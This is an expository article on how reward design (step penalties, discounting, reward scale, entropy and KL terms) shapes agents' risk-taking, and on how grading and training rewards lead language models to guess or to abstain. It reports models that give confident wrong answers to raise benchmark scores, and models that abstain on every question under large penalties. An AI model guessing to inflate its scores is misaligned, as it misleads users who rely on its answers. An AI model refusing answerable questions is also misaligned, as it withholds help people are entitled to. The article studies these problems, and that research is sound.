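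In tasks that never end, adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return whatever the agent does. In practice, the shift can still ruin training. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated movement tasks and found that four popular learning methods failed catastrophically in almost every task. With γ at 0.99, that shift adds 10,000 to every return. One likely reason for the failures is that a network must then detect differences of a few points between actions whose returns all include that 10,000.

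### The price of time

A penalty for each step favors faster routes, which are often riskier in a stochastic environment. With a penalty of c per step, the sure route returns 1 − 10c and the short route returns 0.6 − 2c on average. These are equal at c = 0.05, so the agent switches to the short route once the penalty exceeds 0.05.

If the designer multiplies only the final rewards by ten, the comparison becomes 10 − 10c against 6 − 2c, and the switch moves to a step cost of 0.5. A team that raises the reward for finishing without changing the step cost therefore makes its agent more patient, even if it doesn't mean to. Multiplying the step cost by ten as well restores the original choice.

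The break-even probability of the short route is 1 − 4c.

| Step cost | Sure route | Short route | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0% |

At a step cost above 0.25, the agent prefers certain failure in two steps to certain success in ten. The rewards for failure and success are still −1 and 1, so someone who read only those two numbers would not see the problem.

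Discounting also makes the agent favour the short route. With no step cost and a discount factor of γ, the reward at the end of the sure route is worth γ⁹, and the average reward at the end of the short one is worth 0.6γ. These are equal when γ⁸ = 0.6, so the agent takes the risk when γ is below about 0.94. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that a discount factor can be read as the chance that the next step will happen. An agent with γ at 0.94 therefore evaluates the eight extra steps of the sure route as if they carried a 39 per cent risk of ending with nothing.

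The same arithmetic also applies in a deterministic environment. In a University of Massachusetts quiz, an agent stands one step from a square worth 1 and three steps from a square worth 10. It prefers the distant square only if γ is above the square root of one tenth, about 0.32.

Discounting and step costs have different effects, however. In the route example, discounting gives a break-even probability of (1 + γ⁸)/2, which is 96 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 72 per cent at γ = 0.9. This probability never falls below 50 per cent, because discounting can shrink the sure reward towards 0 but can't make it negative. A step cost can make the sure reward negative, which pushes the break-even probability below 50 per cent.

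Discounting is also dangerous because it gives less weight to late harm. If γ is 0.95 and the −1 for failure arrives 50 steps after the agent has taken the short route, the break-even probability drops from 83 to 69 per cent, although the harm is as large as before.

Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to acceptable risk. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes an underwater robot that follows a pipeline and receives a bonus for completing its route. Its developers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the robot's planning horizon relative to that bonus. This change reduced the discounted value of a bonus 50 steps away from 61 per cent of its full value to 8 per cent. In the study of endless tasks, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made all four learning methods perform worse, so an agent that should value distant rewards may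 be hard to train.

### A slippery grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* contains the best-known example of how the penalty for each step affects the risks an agent takes. The figures here come from chapter 17 of the third edition, *Making Complex Decisions*. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a small grid and has to leave through one of two exits, worth +1 and −1.

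| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | A | −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | B | C |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes where it intended 80 per cent of the time and slips to each side, at right angles, 10 per cent of the time. If it hits a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. An agent that tried to go up twice and right three times, regardless of where it landed, would reach the good exit in five moves only 33 per cent of the time. It therefore needs a policy that specifies an action for every square, including those it reaches by accident.

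The reward for each step spent outside the exits determines how much risk the best policy takes.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Run to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from B, but go straight up from A |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
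| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these bands. In square A, the agent that takes no risk walks left into the wall repeatedly until a slip carries it up or down. In corner C, it likewise pushes against the edge of the grid. Neither action can land it in the bad exit, and the wasted time reduces its total reward only slightly.

The threshold of −0.0221 comes from corner C. If the agent pushes down, it has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of slipping left to B, so leaving takes ten steps on average. If it tries to go left, it leaves after 1.1 steps on average, but one departure in nine goes up into the bad exit. Caution therefore costs 8.9 extra steps and removes a one in nine chance of losing V + 1 points, where V is the expected return from B. The two balance when

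step cost = (V + 1)/80.

V is about 0.77 at that point, which gives 0.0221.

A similar calculation for B shows that the textbook's standard reward of −0.04 is close to the point where the policy changes. From B, the long way round takes 8.4 steps on average and ends in the bad exit 2.6 per cent of the time. Going up past A takes 4.1 steps and ends there 12.2 per cent of the time. The exits are 2 points apart, so the safer route gains 0.19 points on average at the exit but takes 4.3 more steps. It is therefore better only if the penalty per step is below about 0.045, which the standard 0.04 narrowly satisfies. Gao calculates values of 0.651 for going left and 0.632 for going up, before deducting the penalty for the step itself.

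The danger is much smaller from the starting square. The agent slips into the bad exit 1.4 per cent of the time at −0.04, and 2.7 per cent of the time in the range of rewards where it takes the shortest route. A designer who tested the agent only from the start could easily miss how differently it behaves at B.

Multiplying every reward in the grid by ten also multiplies the thresholds by ten, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy changes if only the two exit rewards are multiplied by ten. With exits worth +1 and −1 and a reward of −0.1 per step, the agent takes the shortest route and accepts the risk. With exits worth +10 and −10, the same step reward is equivalent to −0.01 on the original scale, and the agent takes no risk.

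The grid also shows that adding a constant to returns can be harmless. Hahsler's *MDP* programs a version in which the last move, into an exit, has no penalty. Every episode that ends has exactly one last move, so its return rises by 0.04. The expected return from the start is 0.745 instead of the textbook's 0.705, and the best policy is the same. The penalty per step can affect the best policy because episodes have different numbers of steps.

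A deadline can have the same effect as a large penalty per step. The textbook considers an agent in B with three steps left. It has to go straight up past the bad exit, because it can't reach the good exit in time by the long way. With the same rewards but 100 steps left, it can take the long way.

### When the agent supplies the noise

The grid's slippery floor can send an agent in a direction it didn't choose. Even without a slippery floor, an agent can step the wrong way if it sometimes acts at random, as most agents do while they are learning. Cliff walking, another standard example, shows this effect. The start and the goal are in the two bottom corners of a grid, usually twelve squares wide, and the squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. It always moves in the direction it picks,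 but one time in ten it picks at random, to explore.

The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. It is safe for an agent that never explores, but an agent that explores has a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly stepping off the cliff on each move along the edge, which reduces its score by 2.5 points on average. Over the ten squares above the cliff, the average loss is about 25 points, and the chance of at least one fall is 22 per cent. A detour along the top of the grid adds only 4 moves.

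Two closely related learning methods reach different conclusions about this. Both estimate the value of each action by adding the reward it brings to the estimated value of what follows. They differ in what they assume will follow:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent is about to do something else.
- SARSA uses the value of the action the agent really takes next, including random ones.

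Q-learning learns what the agent would earn if it stopped exploring, so it settles on the route along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off during training. SARSA learns what the agent earns while it explores, so it takes the detour. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both methods end up with the route along the edge.

If the agent will stop exploring after training, Q-learning's route along the edge is the best one, and the agent falls only during training. If it will keep exploring, SARSA has the better policy. Q-learning ignores the agent's own future random actions, but it would account for a slippery floor, because slips change where the agent lands and so appear in the data it learns from. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) treat the cliff example as an early sign that training with noise can make an agent keep its distance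 from danger.

### How experts misjudge accumulated reward

A designer has to add up rewards over time to predict whether an agent will hurry, linger or take a risk. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour each to design a reward function and train an agent with it.

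The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Fifty-three per cent of the participants submitted rewards whose best policy was not the one they wanted in every layout of the grid, usually because they had rated how good each state was, one at a time. Overall, 83 per cent reasoned this way, and only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, explaining that this was better than being thirsty. Under those rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

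Walking from the water to the food is a gamble, because the agent may become thirsty on the way and have to turn back. It arrives without becoming thirsty 73 per cent of the time if the two are 3 steps apart, but only 39 per cent of the time if they are 9 steps apart. Staying at the water is safe, and if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is positive, the agent receives it at every step it stays there. This may be why 83 per cent of the reward functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent when they were as far apart as possible.

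One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet their reward function gave 0.5 points for it and failed in the harder layout. Knowing that rewards accumulate evidently isn't enough, and the designer also has to calculate the total.

Participants didn't need to take this risk, because a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and every available learning method could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of them added something. These results come from one small task and one hour of work. A team with more time might catch such errors, but a real project usually has more than four numbers to set, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

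Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions for this task at different discount factors. They ranked the functions by how long the agent went without hunger throughout training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Part of the difference reflects how fast the agents learned rather than which policy was best. Still, a designer who tunes rewards by trial and error at one discount factor can't expect them to work at another.

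### Temperature and overall scale

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected return exactly. It does make a difference when the objective includes a term besides reward, because that term isn't multiplied too.

A common extra term is a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. The agent then maximises

expected return + α × entropy,

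where entropy measures how random its choices are. For two options, the entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and about 0.69 if it picks each half the time. The number α is the temperature, and it sets how many points of return the agent will give up for randomness.

Suppose two options have expected returns of 0.3 and 0.2, and let p be the probability of choosing the better one. Raising p gains return at a rate of 0.1, the gap between the options. Once p is above one half, it also loses entropy at a rate of log(p/(1 − p)). The best p is where the gain and the loss balance:

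log(p/(1 − p)) = gap/α.

At a temperature of 0.1, the right-hand side is 1, and the agent chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right-hand side becomes 10, and the agent chooses the better option 99.995 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 instead has the same effect, because the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the rewards to the temperature.

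An agent with a high temperature will therefore sometimes gamble even when the gamble is worth less than the alternative. When the delivery robot's path succeeds 15 per cent of the time, the path is worth 6.5 and the gate 10. At a temperature of 10, the robot still takes the path in 41 per cent of deliveries. Multiplying its rewards by ten cuts this to 3 per cent. Rescaling doesn't change the break-even probability or which option the robot takes more often, only how consistently it takes that option.

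When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the reward scale can also change which option it prefers. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a two-step example. The agent's first action takes it to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, it gets 1 for choosing a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 for any other number between −1 and 1. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it does. Nothing in this environment is random, so the best policy is to go to the good state and choose a number near 0.

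At a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus reverses this. When an agent picks evenly from a continuous range, the entropy is the logarithm of the range's width. The safe range in the good state has a width of 0.2, so its entropy is −1.61. In the bad state, the agent can choose freely from a range of width 2, which gives 0.69. Ignoring a slight discount, the good state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 and the bad one −1 + 0.69 = −0.31, so the agent goes to the bad state and takes a guaranteed loss. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method with an entropy bonus, learned to do this, while PPO, another widely used method, learned the right policy. By the same calculation, multiplying every reward by 1.2 would make the good state the better one again.

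The same preference for states with more options can also protect an agent. Massiani and colleagues studied the cliff task with an entropy bonus in place of random exploration. At the edge, one of the four moves is fatal, so an agent that avoids falling has only three to choose from and earns a smaller bonus there. At higher temperatures, which give the bonus more weight, the agent's most likely path ran farther from the edge and took longer to reach the goal. In their tests, such paths generally held up better when the researchers disturbed the agent's actions. Scaling up all the rewards would make the bonus relatively smaller and bring the path back towards the cliff.

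An entropy bonus makes an agent avoid places where only a few actions are acceptable. This is useful when those places are cliff edges, but harmful when the only way to succeed leads through such a place. Zhang and colleagues found this harm in a simulated drone that had to follow a path. SAC learned the task with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics, where PPO could succeed.

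Because the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, later versions of SAC adjust it automatically. *SACn* (2025) explains that designers originally set the temperature by hand and now set a minimum for the entropy. If all rewards grow tenfold, the temperature can grow tenfold too, and the behaviour stays the same. The pipeline robot uses this scheme, but its developers don't let the temperature fall below 0.018. That limit is in units of reward, so once the temperature reaches it, the overall scale of the rewards affects behaviour again.

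### Staying close to a reference policy

Language models often train with a different extra term. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores serve as rewards. The scores contain errors that the language model might learn to exploit. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of training. The objective becomes

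expected reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones.

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) expresses this for a pair of answers:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + reward gap/β.

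If the reference policy gives two answers equal chances, the result is the same as with an entropy bonus. With β at 0.1 and rewards of 0.3 and 0.2, the model picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying both rewards by ten raises this to 99.995 per cent.

But a reference policy is usually more likely to give some answers than others. Suppose it picks the better of two answers only 10 per cent of the time. With the original rewards, the trained model picks the better answer 23 per cent of the time, so it still usually gives the worse one. With the rewards multiplied by ten, it picks the better answer 99.96 per cent of the time. If one answer is a risky guess and the other an admission of ignorance, the scale of the rewards can decide which one the model usually gives, even though rescaling doesn't change the probability of being right above which guessing has the higher expected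 reward.

When rewards are very large or β is very small, the reference policy has almost no influence except to rule out answers it could never have produced. The model then concentrates on the highest-scoring of the remaining answers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. This is good if the scores are right, but any errors in them also take full effect.

Recent experiments suggest that the formula does not fully predict the result of training, since two objectives with the same optimum can produce different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a procedure that trains a model, makes the result the new reference policy, and trains again. In theory, k rounds of this are equivalent to dividing β by k, or to multiplying the rewards by k. Ten rounds at the original scale would also take the model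 from 73 to 99.995 per cent. In the experiments, repeated resets and a lower β reached similar scores from the learned reward model, but repeated resets did significantly better on the true reward.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, found that the penalty mostly hindered training, because the model was supposed to move far from its starting point. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the overall scale of the rewards does not affect the best policy. It can still affect learning, unless the training method cancels it by dividing the rewards for each group of answers by their spread.

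*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent trained with PPO to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it ran. With the original rewards, the agent settled too early on poor policies. Rescaled rewards encouraged it to explore, but made learning so unstable that it lost the good policies it found. In tests of six entropy coefficients between 0 and 1 with the original rewards, higher coefficients led the agent to try more varied policies.

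The reward scale can also differ between questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains language models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a stated target p. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), the penalty that follows from the break-even formula. The large penalties at high targets caused sharp swings in training. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave the high targets just as dominant.

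The remedy is to multiply the rewards for each question by (1 − p)ᵇ, where the exponent b sets how strongly to shrink them at high targets. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering then has an expected reward of

(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − p).

The first factor is always positive, so answering is still worthwhile exactly when q is above p. At b = 1, a wrong answer never loses more than 1 point, but a correct answer at a target of 99 per cent earns only 0.01. The designer therefore has to choose between penalties that disrupt training and rewards too small to have much effect.

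## Guessing and abstaining in language models

A language model that answers questions faces the same kind of choice as the delivery robot. When it is unsure, it can guess and risk being wrong, or it can abstain, usually by saying that it does not know. Abstaining is the safe option, less useful than a correct answer but better than a false one.

A common scoring method gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining then earns the same as a wrong answer, so the break-even probability is 0. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a random date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". A wrong date would be a hallucination, the term researchers use for a plausible but false statement produced by a language model.

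### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps hallucinations persist. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under it, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right, and that is better than a certain 0. If two models know the same amount, the one that guesses when unsure has a higher expected score than the one that abstains.

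They also examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

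| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. If a full point were subtracted instead, the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51, so both would do better by never answering.

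Benchmarks influence which models and methods developers keep, but they don't train a model, and OpenAI accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. Many reasoning models, however, also train on the same rewards of 1 and 0, with a program checking each answer, so the incentive to guess acts directly on the model.

Still, grading may not be the main cause of false answers. Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text before anyone rewards its answers. No pattern connects a person's birthday to other facts, so a model can't work it out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

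*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists grading as one of four sources of hallucination. The others are the limits of computation, flaws in the training data, and the randomness that lets a model write creatively. The paper also proves that every model must hallucinate on some questions, but the proof counts any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A model that lacks an answer can avoid saying anything false if it is free to abstain, and the reward affects whether it abstains or guesses.

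### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence target t in each question, with instructions to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). The break-even formula gives the same penalty when the required chance of success is t.

The penalty is 1 at a target of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. The 2025 text gives 2 for the 75 per cent target, but 2 is the penalty for a target of 67 per cent. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives the correct value of 3.

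The later version also describes an equivalent rule without penalties, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. At a target of 75 per cent, for example, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first rule. Because this is a positive affine transformation, the incentives are the same.

Examiners have long taken off marks for wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. They usually tell candidates about the penalty, but most earlier tests of hallucination applied one without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores higher than one that often abstains if the penalty is small, but lower if it is large. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it guesses to suit either case.

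To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below shows the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
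| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would discard the safeguard if judging only by accuracy, but keep it if judging by the penalised score. Scoring with a penalty is enough to reverse the decision, because the safeguard raised penalised scores even when the questions didn't mention a penalty. Stating the penalty also raised every model's score, with or without the safeguard.

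The models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models responded even less to stated penalties. They set penalties for wrong answers from 1 to 100 on tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. Yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why one found some adjustment and the other almost none.

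Grading practice has changed little so far. In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues still found that most popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong. They mention one recent exception, a "net score" that subtracts a point for each mistake, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* asks for many correct answers and few incorrect ones. However, developers often report only the accuracy.

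OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They don't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so they don't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

### Training with a penalty of one point

Developers can also put the penalty into the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes the break-even probability 50 per cent.

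The training method has the model write several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response is false and another is "I don't know", both score −1 under a right-or-wrong reward, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the third reward, the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. A correct response in the group raises the average and can push the abstention below it.

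The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct, abstain or wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

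The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. Compared with the model trained with three rewards, the model trained with two attempted about 24 more questions per hundred, and got 4 more right and 20 more wrong. If the extra questions were ones on which the other model abstained, the two-reward model answered about 16 per cent of them correctly, far below the 50 per cent that would justify attempting them. This is stronger evidence that rewards cause guessing than a comparison of finished products, because only the reward differed between the two models.

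Results were similar across CRAG and three other question sets, again with documents, where wrong answers fell from 54 to 19 per cent for Llama and from 47 to 15 per cent for Qwen. Llama answered 44 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 52 per cent under the right-or-wrong reward. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent and its correct answers rose slightly.

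### Too much abstention

A model that abstains too readily is safe but not very useful. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The formula gives the break-even probabilities in this table.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
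| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 works best. However, they judged the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives an abstention 0 points. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model in the last row scores about 52 per hundred questions and the one in the middle row 49.

*Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) reports an early experiment with a system that looked up facts in a database where some answers were missing. When "no answer" earned as much as a correct answer, the system learned to give that response every time. With equal rewards, the break-even probability is 100 per cent, so even a near-certain answer isn't worth the risk.

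Another remedy is to penalise the model for abstaining on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without the penalty, the model refused many answerable questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 restored much of that accuracy, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the reward during training, raising it for questions the model usually gets wrong and lowering it if the model abstains too often overall.

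*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the rewards in *TruthRL* for keeping the threshold at 50 per cent however hard the questions are. Its alternative reward for abstaining runs from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all of them succeed. But the threshold stays at 50 per cent, because answering and abstaining both earn 0 on average when half the attempts succeed. The new reward only widens the difference between them on either side of that point, which may make the threshold easier to learn. A fixed threshold is also the right one if every wrong answer does the same harm, because the chance of being right that makes answering worthwhile is then the same for hard and easy questions.

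### Choosing a larger penalty

For some uses, a 50 per cent chance of being right is far too low. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Mohamadi and colleagues studied larger penalties with Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake. Answering therefore breaks even with abstaining when the probability of being correct is λ/(1 + λ).

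They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy had a different penalty:

- With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong.
- At a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5 per cent and abstained on 19.5 per cent, which leaves 3 per cent for wrong or malformed answers.
- At a penalty of 10, it got fewer than 1 per cent wrong.
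- At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

Between the extremes, the models mostly abstained on the right puzzles, declining roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the easier ones and 60 to 95 per cent of the harder ones.

The collapse at a penalty of 20 was a failure of training, since the reward favoured a better policy than always abstaining. When the researchers deducted 20 points per mistake from the model trained with a penalty of 10, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while abstaining every time would have scored 0.

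On difficult competition mathematics, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed what caution costs.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 reduced correct answers by one per hundred questions and wrong answers by five. Raising it from 0 to 10 reduced correct answers by 26 and wrong answers by 9, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

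No model was best for every use. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.837 points when mistakes lost no points and −2.36 when each mistake lost 20. A developer therefore has to know how heavily mistakes will count before training, or train several models. One model was given the penalty in its instructions but responded only weakly to it.

When one model abstains, another can take the question. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and turned to bolder ones only when it abstained. On the puzzles, this got 88 per cent of answers right with 2.2 queries on average, compared with 84 per cent for the boldest model alone. The benefit was small in mathematics, where a chain that stopped before the boldest model got 88.5 per cent right and 6.9 per cent wrong, about the same as the single model with a penalty of 1.

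### Rewarding honest confidence

The developer doesn't have to choose a threshold if the model states how sure it is and leaves the user to decide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

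where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which statisticians use to judge forecasts. It grows as the stated confidence moves away from what happened.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to pick a less likely one. If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, a model that states 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. A model that states 1 earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

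Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, this earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer with a chance of being right.

Not every score that rewards honesty can replace the squared error, either. A common alternative uses the logarithm of the confidence, and its penalties have no upper limit. Under that score, a model that honestly reported 50% confidence in an answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more.

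Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They trained another version on mathematics. The table compares each with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

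| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR made the stated confidence much more accurate with little or no loss of correct answers. Changing the reward helped more than changing the instructions. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

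On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. A separate program trained to judge the ordinary HotpotQA model's answers did almost as well there, with an error of 0.24, but it requires running a second large model.

A user can turn stated confidence into abstention by ignoring any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, say 50 per cent for a quiz and 99 per cent for a drug dose. This is only as reliable as the stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues applied thresholds to a model trained on mathematics in the style of RLCR. It matched their own method when mistakes were not penalised, but scored lower when they were, especially when the penalty was large.

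A more recent paper, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), nevertheless favours a reward close to RLCR. It argues that training can collapse when abstention is just another response the model can choose. It calls this a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, because even when a penalty sets the right odds, training can fail to reach the policy those odds favour.

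## When training misses the intended odds

The break-even formula describes an agent that already follows the best policy. Training has to find that policy through many small changes, and it can fail even if every reward is right. For example, researchers who trained models with penalties based on confidence targets have ended up with some that ignored the target, some that almost never abstained and some that never answered. Two papers from October 2026 trace these failures to different parts of the training method.

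### How rewards become behaviour

Language models usually learn from rewards by a policy-gradient method. The model samples an answer and receives a reward. The method then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making the answer more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The difference between the reward and the expected reward is called the advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment. The size of a penalty affects training only through the advantages.

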